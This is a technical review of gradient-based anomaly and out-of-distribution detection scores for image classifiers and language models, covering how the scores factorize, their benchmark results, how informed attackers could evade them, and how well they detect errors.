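The size of a raw gradient depends mostly on the few layers where gradients are large. The Fisher information metric corrects for this by dividing out their usual size. If g is the gradient written as a column of numbers, the squared size is

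gᵀF⁻¹g

where F is the average of ggᵀ over samples that the model generates. For one of their models, which had 44 million parameters, F would take up about 7,700 terabytes. In the parts they could compute, the entries on the diagonal were about five times as large as the others, so they treat F within each layer as a constant times the identity matrix. That leaves one squared ℓ2 norm per layer.

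The method then takes the logarithm of each norm and fits a normal distribution to its values on ordinary data held out from training. The anomaly score is the negative logarithm of the joint density of all the norms. Suppose one layer's log norm has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. An input with a log norm of either 0.5 or 3.5 is three standard deviations from the mean, which adds 3²/2 = 4.5 to its score compared with an input at the mean.

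The score therefore flags unusually small gradients as well as large ones. Dauncey and colleagues expect larger gradients on unusual inputs, because training should leave the gradient close to zero on data like the training data. But training can bring the average gradient close to zero while the gradients for single examples remain large and cancel out, which weakens the argument. Their plots do generally show larger gradient norms on unusual images, and the two-sided score does not assume this.

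Dauncey and colleagues trained models on five image collections and tested each on the other four. For Glow, a model that converts images to random noise by reversible steps, the gradient-based score has an average AUROC of 0.85 on single images over the twenty pairs. The comparison method, which flags images whose likelihood is too high or too low, averages 0.73. For diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, the gradient-based score averages 0.73 and the comparison method 0.70. The gradient-based score did poorly on some pairs. With a Glow model trained on small ImageNet pictures, its AUROC against celebrity faces was 0.30, although this rose to 0.85 for groups of five faces scored together. Dauncey and colleagues question whether a model trained on such varied pictures should treat other natural images as unusual.

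### Image scores from 2025 and 2026

Newer papers still use the older scores. *DAVIS* (2026) describes GradNorm, in its original sense, among other detection methods, and *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) applies the layer-by-layer Fisher score to partly trained generative models.

Among the new scores, GradPCA relies on direction instead of size. Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, compute the parameter gradient of the highest logit. In a well-trained classifier, images of the same class tend to have similar gradients, so the average gradients of the classes span a small space that contains most of what ordinary images produce. They find this space with principal component analysis, a standard method for identifying the main directions in a set of data. For a new input with gradient g, and an overall average gradient ḡ, the score is

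(length of the part of g − ḡ inside the space) ÷ (length of g − ḡ)

If the part inside has length 4 and the part outside has length 3, the whole has length 5 and the score is 4/5, or 0.8. Doubling both parts doesn't change the score. A low score marks the input as unusual.

Dauncey and colleagues argued against using the gradient's direction because gradients near the end of training are small and point in varying directions. This objection applies to the gradient of the training objective. Training does not push the gradient of the highest logit toward zero, so that gradient's direction can remain stable.

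GradPCA had the highest average AUROC in a comparison on six benchmarks, which paired each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with two networks. Detectors that rely on regular structure, as GradPCA does, tended to do best on networks first trained on a large general dataset, while detectors that rely on signs of uncertainty were more competitive on networks trained only for the task.

*Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) computes the gradient of the highest logit with respect to the features near the end of the network. In a sample of 1,000 ImageNet images and 1,000 unusual ones, the gradient was concentrated in fewer features for the unusual images. The method suppresses those features to lower the network's confidence. However, the last layer of a standard ResNet-50 is linear, so the gradient with respect to its input features is the weights of the predicted class. If the experiment used those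 features, the difference in concentration can only reflect which classes the network predicted for each group.

*TriScore* (2026) combines several scores, one of which is the squared margin divided by the squared length of a gradient with respect to the features. This ratio is the square of the simple estimate of distance to an adversarial change, measured in features instead of pixels. The combined score had an AUROC of about 0.80 in ordinary tests and between 0.62 and 0.64 under attack, depending on where in the network the gradient was taken.

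### Gradient scores for language models

A language model has no short list of classes, so recent methods use a fixed reply in place of a label. GradSafe, from 2024, pairs a user's prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient of the loss on that reply with respect to the model's parameters. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models*, explain that unsafe prompts tend to produce gradients that point in similar directions in certain parts of the model. GradSafe's score is the cosine similarity, within those parts, between the new prompt's gradient and the average gradient of a few known unsafe prompts. A high score therefore means that the prompt resembles known unsafe prompts, not that it is unfamiliar to the model.

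Yang and colleagues argue that GradSafe misses prompts whose gradients are large for the same weights but have opposite signs. Their method, GradCoo, rescales the gradient and drops the signs. For each part of the model, it multiplies the new gradient entry by entry with a safe reference and adds up the products to get a, then does the same with an unsafe reference to get b. The score is the average of b/(a + b) over all parts. A part with a = 4 and b = 6 contributes 0.6 to that average.

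GradCoo and GradSafe are evaluated by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and roughly the share of unsafe prompts for a random one. On a test set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, where chance is 0.44, GradCoo reached 0.955 and GradSafe 0.936. On prompts from real users, they reached 0.789 and 0.755. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (2026) extends the idea by computing one gradient for the reply "Sure" and another for "Sorry".

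The choice of harmless examples can matter more than such refinements. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) applied GradSafe to conversations by scoring short windows of the user's messages and keeping the highest score. This method separated attacks from artificial harmless conversations almost perfectly, but did much worse with real harmless ones.

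Gradients can also help predict wrong answers. *Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) pairs a question with a fixed reply, such as "Sure" or "Unfortunately", and computes the gradient in each layer. It then compares this gradient with the average gradients for questions that the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or declined to answer. A small second network uses the cosine similarities to predict whether the model will get the question wrong. The method doesn't need the model's own answer, because the gradient is computed from the question and the fixed reply.

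The method separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.86 across eleven models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions. On one of those sets, its AUROC was 0.81 to 0.86, compared with 0.73 to 0.79 for the model's own confidence. Kamat and colleagues state that the last five layers hold over 97% of the useful signal. But the first five layers alone kept 96–97% of the full method's accuracy, so different layers seem to carry much the same information.

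### Cost in backward passes

| Score | Backward passes per new input |
|---|---|
| GradNorm | 1, through the last layer only |
| Lee and AlRegib, and purview | 1 |
| GraN | 1, plus a second forward pass for the blurred copy |
| Geometric gradient analysis | 1 for each class |
| Fisher approach | 1 |
| GradPCA | 1, through the chosen layers |
| GradSafe and GradCoo | 1 per prompt |
| GradSafe on conversations | 1 per user message |
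| *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* | 2, one for each reply |
| Grad Detect | 1 |

These counts leave out preparing reference gradients and training detectors. For Grad Detect, the backward pass roughly doubled the time per question, and restricting it to the last five layers reduced the total to about 1.5 times the original. Geometric gradient analysis takes ten passes for CIFAR-10 and would take a thousand for ImageNet, although Schwinn and colleagues report that they could reduce the computation substantially with little loss in detection. All of these scores require access to the model's weights, so people who can use a model only through a company's interface cannot compute them.

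## Whether gradients add information to an anomaly score

A backward pass takes time and requires access to the weights, but for GradNorm it adds no information to the anomaly score. The score can be calculated exactly from the features entering the last layer and the softmax probabilities, both of which the network has already computed in the forward pass.

### Rewriting GradNorm and ExGrad

Call the features hᵢ, the logits zⱼ and the probabilities pⱼ, with C classes. The cross-entropy with a uniform label is

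L = −(1/C) × (log p₁ + … + log p_C) = log(e^z₁ + … + e^z_C) − (1/C) × (z₁ + … + z_C)

The first term changes with zⱼ at the rate pⱼ and the second at the rate 1/C, so the derivative of L with respect to zⱼ is pⱼ − 1/C. Multiplying by the feature hᵢ gives the gradient for each weight, as in the earlier formula, and the sum of the absolute values is a product:

GradNorm = (sum of |hᵢ|) × (sum of |pⱼ − 1/C|)

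The first factor is the size of the feature vector. The second is twice the total variation distance between the predicted probabilities and a uniform distribution, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Huang and colleagues derived this product and, on ImageNet, measured an AUROC of 0.75 for feature size alone, 0.82 for the output factor alone and 0.86 for the product. They took this as a sign that gradients combine two kinds of information, but multiplying the two factors gives the same score without computing gradients.

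Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, propose another score, ExGrad, and show that it splits in the same way. ExGrad takes each class k in turn, computes the ℓ1 norm of the gradient of log pₖ, and averages these norms using the predicted probabilities as weights. In the last layer, the derivative of log pₖ is 1 − pₖ with respect to the logit of class k and −pⱼ with respect to any other logit. The absolute values add up to (1 − pₖ) + (1 − pₖ), so

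ExGrad = 2 × (sum of |hᵢ|) × (sum of pₖ(1 − pₖ))

The output factor is now small for a confident prediction, but the features of a familiar input tend to be large, so the two factors partly offset each other. In the earlier numerical example, the output factor is 0.185 for the familiar input and 0.66 for the unusual one, which is about 3.6 times as large. ExGrad is 1.11 for the familiar input and 1.58 for the unusual one, which is only about 1.4 times as large.

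The argument extends beyond these two scores. For any label that is fixed or depends only on the prediction, each entry in the last-layer gradient is a feature multiplied by the difference between the predicted probability of a class and the probability the label gives it. Anyone who has the features and predicted probabilities can therefore compute the whole gradient without backpropagation, so even its direction adds no information.

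### Igoe and colleagues' comparison

Igoe and colleagues compared seven gradient scores, including GradNorm and ExGrad, with scores that used only the output factors of those two. They used three small datasets: handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10. They trained a network on each dataset and treated the other two as unusual data, which made six pairs. They then tested some of the scores on the ImageNet network and four collections of unusual images that Huang and colleagues had used.

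| Score | Mean AUROC, six small pairs | Mean AUROC, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 0.906 | 0.864 |
| GradNorm's output factor alone | 0.935 | 0.816 |
| ExGrad | 0.925 | 0.694 |
| ExGrad's output factor alone | 0.933 | 0.799 |
| Largest softmax probability | 0.932 | 0.792 |
| Energy score | 0.910 | 0.827 |
| Feature size × energy score | 0.896 | 0.879 |

On the small datasets, the output factor alone did better than GradNorm on five of the six pairs. The exception was CIFAR-10 against house numbers, where GradNorm scored 0.995 and the output factor scored 0.948.

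These pairs are a weak test, though. Digits and photographs differ in obvious ways, and there were only three networks, each with ten classes. Even one of the seven scores that should be zero for every input partly separated the data. It averages the gradients of log pₖ, weighted by the predicted probabilities, before taking the norm. That average is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1, but the score still had an AUROC of 0.74 in the last layer, presumably from rounding errors.

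On ImageNet, which is harder, multiplying the output factor by feature size raised the AUROC from 0.816 to 0.864. But feature size times the energy score, which involves no gradient, did better than GradNorm on all four collections. Igoe and colleagues reached 0.917 by measuring feature size with a different norm, though they acknowledge that they chose the norm using the test data. The results still support their main conclusion that GradNorm's success comes from combining features with outputs, and that other combinations can do at least as well.

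### What the factorization leaves out

The factorization covers only the last layer. In an earlier fully connected layer, the gradient is still a product of the layer's inputs and an error signal, but the error signal depends on the weights of every later layer and on which units are active, so computing it takes a backward pass. Strictly speaking, the gradient still adds no information, since the input and the weights determine everything the network computes. It is useful only if it makes unusual inputs easier to recognize.

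Igoe and colleagues doubt that gradients add information to an anomaly score. They designed a score, BatchGrad, that adds one training image of each class to the loss, so that the gradient is small only if the network fits these familiar images as well as the new one. If gradients in earlier layers reveal missing features, BatchGrad should work best with all the layers, but its mean AUROC was 0.787 with all layers and 0.925 with the last layer alone. This gap comes entirely from the CIFAR-10 network, where the version with all layers was at chance on both pairs. On the other four pairs, both versions average 0.93. The experiment therefore gives no sign that gradients from earlier layers help, and only the CIFAR-10 results suggest that they hurt.

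BatchGrad, like GradNorm, also reduces the gradient to its size. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keep its direction. Their method works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the energy score with respect to all the network's parameters, which requires no label.
2. Rescale each entry using its mean and variance on the training data.
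3. Project the result onto a small space. For ImageNet, the average gradients of the 1,000 classes define this space. For most of the CIFAR-10 networks, it consists of the 200 main directions in the training gradients.
4. Give the projected gradient to an existing detector in place of the network's features.

The projection discards little of the gradient for familiar images but most of it for unusual ones. On CIFAR-10, the part outside the 200 directions had 8% of the gradient's length for ordinary test images and 87% for images of house numbers. GradPCA uses the same regularity.

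On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Wu and colleagues got their best results with ReAct, a detector that clips unusually large values before computing the energy score. The table gives the percentage of unusual images that ReAct accepted with its threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, so lower is better.

| Unusual images | ReAct on features | ReAct on gradients |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 19.5 | 19.9 |
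| SUN (scenes) | 24.1 | 45.3 |
| Places (scenes) | 33.5 | 0.0 |
| Textures | 45.7 | 26.9 |
| **Average** | **30.7** | **23.0** |

Adding the two scores lowered the average to 19.6%, the improvement of 11.15 percentage points reported in the paper's abstract. Gradients alone account for 7.67 points, and that gain depends on Places. Without Places, the averages are 29.8% for features and 30.7% for gradients. Wu and colleagues take the perfect result on Places as a sign of a large difference in gradients, but a quirk of this one network or of how they prepared the images seems at least as likely. The same method accepted 45% of the images in SUN, which also shows scenes, and between 37% and 57% of Places images with other networks.

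They tested three other ImageNet networks, and with ReAct the gradients had a lower average error on all three. If we again leave out Places, the gradients still have a lower average error on two of them (41.7% against 46.5%, and 19.3% against 27.4%), but not on the third.

Some of the gain from running ReAct on gradients could come from a new classifier. Wu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the gradients, but passed the features through the network's original last layer. Their CIFAR-10 results avoid this problem because the detector there needs no classifier and only measures the distance to the nearest training examples. Switching from features to gradients raised its AUROC from 0.958 to 0.963 on a ResNet-18, and by between 0.006 and 0.039 on three other networks. These results are better evidence that gradients help, but most of the gains are small. The backward pass also adds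 computing time, taking up nearly all of the roughly 0.75 seconds needed to score one ImageNet image.

### Results on current benchmarks

GradNorm does much worse on a standard benchmark, *OpenOOD v1.5*, than in the paper that introduced the method. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) divide the benchmark's unusual images into a near group, which is hard to tell from the training data, and an easier far group. They choose detector settings on separate validation images because earlier papers had often tuned them on the test images.

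| Training data | Unusual images | AUROC, GradNorm | AUROC, largest softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| ImageNet | Near | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| ImageNet | Far | 0.90 | 0.85 |

GradNorm is barely better than chance on CIFAR-10. Igoe and colleagues measured 0.91 and 0.995 on digits and house numbers, which are both in the far group, but the difference is probably because they used a different network. Lee and colleagues also found that GradNorm's results varied between networks when they compared it with their purview method. With networks trained on house numbers and CIFAR-10 as the unusual data, its AUROC was 0.98 for a ResNet but 0.38 for a DenseNet, where the unusual images tended to get the higher scores. A possible explanation, based on the factorization, is that an unusual image with large enough features will get a high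 score even if the prediction is uncertain.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured this dependence on the network directly. They ran 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different training methods. GradNorm, the only gradient score among the 21, was one of the weaker detectors overall, but it performed at or near its best on the network with the original training method. The particular pairing of detector and network explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than the choice of either alone. The simplest baseline, the largest softmax probability, also ranked low on average, so GradNorm's weak results are not a reason to use that baseline instead.

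Few gradient scores other than GradNorm have had such a broad test. GradPCA's own comparison, for example, covered only six pairings of a dataset and a network. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests a related idea on the OpenOOD benchmarks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its method samples small changes to the weights and measures how much the output probabilities shift, instead of computing one gradient per input. The version that scores inputs as they arrive performed worse than the best existing detectors. An offline version, which compares each input's pattern of responses with its nearest neighbors, outperformed those detectors on the far group for both datasets.

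Scores that a second network learns from examples also need to be tested on a collection of images that was not used for fitting. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, fitted detectors on part of a collection of unusual images, then tested them on the rest and on a collection they had never seen. A linear detector on CIFAR-100 features had mostly learned to recognize the particular collection, and its AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.75 on the new one, below the 0.81 of a score that required no fitting.

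Lee and AlRegib's detector and the purview method both learn from the same collection they are tested on, so their high figures for unusual images may shrink in the same way. The drop might be smaller for gradient scores, which Lee and Kang did not test. The drop was only about 0.05 for a linear detector that used 13 summary numbers that do not indicate which class an image resembles, and a list of gradient norms is closer to those numbers than to the full features.

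### Adversarial inputs and informed attackers

Gradient norms look more useful for detecting adversarial images. In tests on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, a purview detector trained and tested on the same attack did about as well as the 2022 version described earlier, with an AUROC of 0.99 on AutoAttack. When Lee and colleagues trained a detector only on PGD images, it still reached 0.91 to 0.96 on five of the six other attacks, but 0.61 on the one they call the semantic attack.

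The results for the largest softmax probability suggest that such detectors may pick up unusual confidence. Its AUROC was 0.88 on images from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which left the network less confident than on ordinary images, but 0.05 on images from AutoAttack, which left it more confident. This fits how the attacks search, since Carlini and Wagner's looks for a small change and tends to stop just past the class boundary, while AutoAttack's first step keeps raising the loss. The unusual confidence is therefore a side effect of the particular search, and an attacker could instead aim for ordinary confidence.

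None of these attacks tried to avoid the detector. Suppose the detector rejects any input whose anomaly score s is above a threshold τ. An attacker who doesn't know about it looks for a change δ within the budget such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y

An attacker who knows about it looks for one that also satisfies

s(x + δ) ≤ τ

A high AUROC shows that the changes found by the first search usually break the second condition, but a change that satisfies both may still exist. The first search did not select for a low score, so its results are a poor sample of what an informed attacker would find.

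An attacker can evade a detector just by trying repeatedly. If the detector catches 98% of successful attacks and each new attempt has an independent 2% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts on the same image gets through is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. An attacker who knows the weights can do better by using PGD to maximize the loss minus a multiple of the anomaly score s, which pushes the image toward both a wrong answer and a low score. For GradNorm this is no harder than an ordinary attack, since the score is a simple function of the features and probabilities.

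To attack a score based on earlier layers, the attacker has to differentiate a gradient. Standard software can do this, but the result may be a poor guide in a network of ReLU units, because each unit's slope is constant except for a jump at zero. An informed attack could then fail because of gradient masking, making the detector look secure. The evaluator would have to replace the ReLU units with smooth ones when computing the gradient, much as Athalye and colleagues replaced other steps that blocked their attacks.

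A proper test therefore attacks the classifier and the detector together. It measures the share of images for which the attack finds no change within the budget that both fools the classifier and passes the detector, along with the share of ordinary images that the detector wrongly rejects. Like robust accuracy, the first figure is an upper bound that a better attack could lower. Schwinn and colleagues found that their geometric method remained difficult to evade under informed attacks, but a better attack could also weaken that result.

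## Whether anomalous inputs are the ones a model gets wrong

An anomaly score can estimate vulnerability only if the inputs it marks as unusual tend to be the ones the model gets wrong. This is true by definition for unknown classes, like the airplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. When the classes stay the same and only the conditions change, the classifier may still be right about most of the unusual inputs. It also makes errors on familiar inputs, which a good detector of unusual inputs should not flag.

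### A perfect detector that misses most errors

Suppose a classifier handles 1,000 images, of which 900 resemble its training data and 100 show the same classes in fog.

| Images | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| In fog | 30 | 70 | 100 |

A perfect detector of unusual inputs flags the 100 foggy images and nothing else, so its AUROC for OOD detection is 1. But it catches only 30 of the 75 errors, and the model classified the other 70 flagged images correctly. Discarding the flagged images lowers the error rate from 7.5% to 5%. The detector's AUROC for error detection is 0.66, counting ties as half.

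A second score flags the 100 images on which the classifier is least confident, whether or not they are foggy. The classifier gets 60 of these wrong, which leaves 15 errors among the other 900 images, a rate of 1.7%. This score could still do poorly on an OOD benchmark, because many of the images it flags are familiar.

If the 100 unusual images instead show a class that was not in the model's training data, the model misclassifies all 100, and the perfect detector catches 100 of the 145 errors.

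### Risk and coverage

Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from four research fields: OOD detection, misclassification detection, selective classification (in which a classifier may decline to answer) and predictive uncertainty estimation. Besides judging scores by the classifier's own errors, they argued that a fair comparison should apply one measure to every kind of score, account for any effect the method has on the classifier's accuracy, and test a varied and realistic set of causes of failure.

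They recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system accepts the classifier's answer, and risk is the error rate among those inputs. AURC averages the risk over all possible thresholds for accepting an answer, and lower is better.

Suppose two classifiers each label five images, and we accept their answers from most to least confident. Classifier X is wrong on its third and fifth most confident answers, and classifier Y only on its third.

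| Answers accepted | Risk for X | Risk for Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 40% | 20% |
| **Average (AURC)** | **19.7%** | **15.7%** |

X ranks its errors better, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.5 for Y, but Y has the lower AURC because it makes fewer errors. Jaeger and colleagues found a real case of this with ConfidNet, a method that trains an extra network to estimate the probability of the correct class. ConfidNet had a better AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than averaging the softmax output over 50 runs with randomly disabled units, but a worse (higher) AURC, because the averaging had made the classifier more accurate.

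AURC also has a weakness, because it weights confident errors very heavily. With five images, an error on the most confident answer adds 0.46 to AURC, while an error on the least confident answer adds 0.04. A later variant, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by the total number of inputs instead of the number accepted, so the same two errors add 0.20 and 0.04.

### What the comparison found

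Jaeger and colleagues tested three kinds of shift. Corruption shifts add artificial damage, such as noise, in 15 types and five strengths. Sub-class shifts present a new kind of a known class, such as an unfamiliar breed of ape. New-class shifts present a class that is new to the classifier, either from a similar context, such as a meerkat shown to a classifier of apes and bears, or entirely different, such as a house number. For new-class shifts, they excluded the classifier's errors on familiar images so that the results would measure how well a score detects the new classes.

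The table gives AURC for a vision transformer, a type of image classifier, trained on CIFAR-100. Mahalanobis distance was a leading OOD detector at the time.

| Test images | Largest softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New sub-classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| New classes, CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes, TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
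| New classes, house numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Mahalanobis distance was better on two of the three collections of new classes but worse on everything else. Across all the training sets, softmax confidence was at or near the best on ordinary images and on every shift except new classes, with or without averaging over random runs. The comparison did not include a gradient score.

When softmax probabilities round to exactly 1, which can mask gradients, confident answers can no longer be ranked against each other. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching from the standard 32-bit precision to 64-bit raised the AUROC of softmax confidence for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95. Papers that compared a new score with softmax at the usual precision may therefore have beaten a weakened baseline.

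### The argument that OOD detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors are not suited to recognizing unusual inputs, because they don't measure whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Feature-based detectors measure how far an input's features are from those seen in training, and logit-based detectors measure how unsure the network is about which known class to choose.

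In one experiment, a network trained on images of airplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped heavily. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance.

To find out how much of the problem lies in the features, the researchers trained a linear classifier on features of both familiar and unusual images. A real detector wouldn't have the unusual images to train on, so they treat the classifier's remaining error as a minimum that no detector using those features can beat. This error was over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a difficult image collection, even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data. However, the experiment establishes a minimum only for linear detectors, and a more flexible one might separate the same features better.

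Real detectors did much worse than this limit, partly because they have no way to select the most useful features. Keeping only those features raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But choosing them required examples of the unusual images, and features chosen for one collection made detection worse on others.

Scores based on logits flagged some familiar images as unusual and accepted many unusual ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, which makes a network unsure about them even though they are familiar. The AUROC for telling these photographs from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, the scores also accepted more than 60% of unusual ones on average across 14 ImageNet networks.

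Low confidence on a photograph with several objects is a failure in OOD detection, but it may be a useful warning that the network will choose the wrong label. High confidence on an unknown class is a failure both in OOD detection and in catching errors. The critique therefore doesn't undermine the use of softmax confidence to find errors on known classes, but it does show why confidence misses many errors on unknown ones.

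Li and colleagues also tested outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain on a collection of unusual images. On CIFAR-10, it improved detection for most collections of new classes but lowered accuracy by over 10% on images of known classes under changed conditions. They conclude that developers must decide whether they want a network to detect a shift or classify correctly despite it. They expect many users to prefer correct classification when the shift comes from fog or a different hospital's scanner.

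*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) responds to this critique but calls the new findings complementary rather than trying to rebut it. Balachandran had tested a detector on scanned documents and measured an AUROC of 0.33, well below chance. The test used memos as the unusual class, but the training data also contained memos, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. Removing memos from the training data and retraining the network raised the AUROC to 0.91.

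This fault can be fixed, unlike the limits that Li and colleagues describe. But after fixing it, Balachandran found a gap much like theirs. In 19 corrected tests, a linear classifier trained on examples of both groups separated them with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched the classifier. The memos also show that a benchmark's "unusual" label can be wrong.

### Whether good OOD detectors are worse at finding errors

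Recent comparisons mostly agree with Jaeger and colleagues. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) ranked 22 scores by AURC and AUGRC, and tested error detection and OOD detection separately. Simple scores based on probabilities, including the largest softmax probability, found errors best for both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

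Other scores worked better for OOD detection. On convolutional networks, the energy score and the largest logit did best on unusual images close to the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the features did best on more distant ones. On vision transformers, most of the top-performing scores measured how poorly a few main directions in the training features reproduce a new input's features. All the unusual images showed classes absent from the training data, so these results don't cover familiar classes altered by fog or noise.

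In *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) used OOD scores to detect errors made by networks that recognize actions in video. The table gives the AUROC for this task on four datasets. The three scores in each row come from the same network.

| Dataset | Largest softmax probability | Largest logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
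| EPIC-Kitchens | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| HAC | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Kinetics-600 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

A likely reason is that the energy score and the largest logit depend on the overall size of the logits, while softmax depends only on the gaps between them. An image with logits of 10, 9.9 and 0 has high OOD scores on both measures, which mark it as familiar. But its two leading classes are almost tied, and its largest softmax probability is only 0.52. The model is much more likely to misclassify this image than the cat photograph with logits of 3, 1 and 0, although the cat photograph looks less familiar by both OOD scores.

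Training a model to detect OOD inputs can also make its errors harder to detect. Liu and colleagues explain that outlier exposure narrows the range of the model's confidence on familiar inputs, so confidence is less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

OOD scores still carry some information about errors. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy*, tested four detectors on a CIFAR-10 network. With thresholds that accepted 95% of the familiar images the network classified correctly, the detectors also accepted between 11% and 37% of unusual images. With thresholds that accepted 95% of the familiar images it misclassified, they accepted between 39% and 85%. Misclassified familiar images thus tend to get scores like those of unusual images. OOD benchmarks penalize this overlap, but it is useful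 for finding errors.

### Gradient scores tested on errors

A few studies have tested gradient scores on a classifier's errors. Lust and Condurache tested GraN, their gradient score that uses a blurred copy of the input, on misclassified images from ordinary test sets and on images with enough artificial noise that the network misclassified about half of them. GraN had an average AUROC of 0.89 over 24 tests, compared with 0.73 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.76 for a baseline that used the softmax probability of the predicted class on the blurred copy.

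This is direct evidence that a gradient score can find errors, but the test favored GraN. GraN learned from labeled errors of the same kind as those in each test, and it wasn't compared with the softmax probability on the original image. GraN reached 0.88 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images with one network. Jaeger and colleagues measured 0.94 for plain softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 with a different network, so GraN's advantage might disappear against that baseline. Kamat and colleagues' gradient method for language models outperformed the model's own confidence, but it also learned from labeled errors.

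Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *Counterfactual Gradients-based Quantification of Prediction Trust in Neural Networks*, tested GradNorm, purview and GradTrust, a new score that compares the last-layer gradients for likely classes other than the predicted one, on 14 ImageNet networks. They sorted 50,000 images into 100 bins by each score, plotted accuracy against the bins and measured the area under the curve. On all 14 networks, the area was smaller for GradNorm and purview than for softmax confidence, and larger for GradTrust. The margin between the two leading classes, which needs no gradient, did better than GradTrust on five networks.

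These areas are hard to interpret, though. AlexNet, the least accurate of the networks, classifies about 57% of the images correctly. If each bin held the same number of images, a perfect ranking would give AlexNet an area of at most 0.89, but the reported area for GradTrust is 0.92. The bins may instead divide the range of the score's values, in which case rescaling a score could change its result.

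Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier included GradNorm in their comparison and used measures that depend only on the ranking. Scores based on probabilities were again the best at finding errors. The puzzling areas are therefore not the only evidence that GradNorm is a weak detector of errors.

### What an anomaly score must show

An anomaly score counts as a vulnerability estimate for one input only if it ranks errors above correct answers among inputs from the same conditions. In the fog example, the perfect OOD detector gives every foggy image the same score, so its scores don't separate the 30 errors from the 70 correct answers. The score should also outperform softmax confidence on kinds of shift that weren't used to fit it. If users read the score as a probability of error, about 20% of the inputs with a score of 0.2 should be errors.

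Even a score that meets all these conditions predicts only whether the model's current answer is wrong, and a correct answer may still change after a tiny alteration to the input. To estimate vulnerability to attack, the score would have to track the minimal adversarial distance, which is the size of the smallest change that makes the model err, among correctly classified inputs.

One possible measure of a whole model's vulnerability is the share of its errors that receive normal-looking scores, since these errors give no warning. *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) defines a similar measure. It sets the threshold to accept 95% of correctly classified familiar inputs, then counts how many misclassified inputs from changed conditions are also accepted. The threshold must be fixed this way because otherwise a score could eliminate normal-looking errors by flagging every input.

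The share of errors that look normal can mislead on its own. In the fog example, 45 of the 75 errors look normal, which is 60%. If a second model makes only 20 errors on the same images and 16 of them look normal, its share is 80%, but it makes only 16 undetected errors per 1,000 images instead of 45. The rate of undetected errors is more useful, and AUGRC averages that rate over all thresholds. Both the share and the rate also depend on how well the score suits the model. Krumpl and colleagues found that this varies a great deal between models, so a model could look vulnerable only because the score works badly on it.

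Computing either figure requires correct labels, so it describes errors already found. To estimate vulnerability, it would have to predict new ones. A suitable test could, for example, measure many models' undetected errors under noise and check whether these predict undetected errors in fog better than accuracy alone does. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier computed AUGRC for GradNorm to compare scores, not to predict which models would fail. Lust and Condurache didn't run such a test either, nor did Prabhushankar and AlRegib. A score for single inputs may also be the wrong starting point. In *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (2024), GradNorm was worse at estimating accuracy than a score designed for whole datasets.

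## Estimating accuracy on shifted data from gradients

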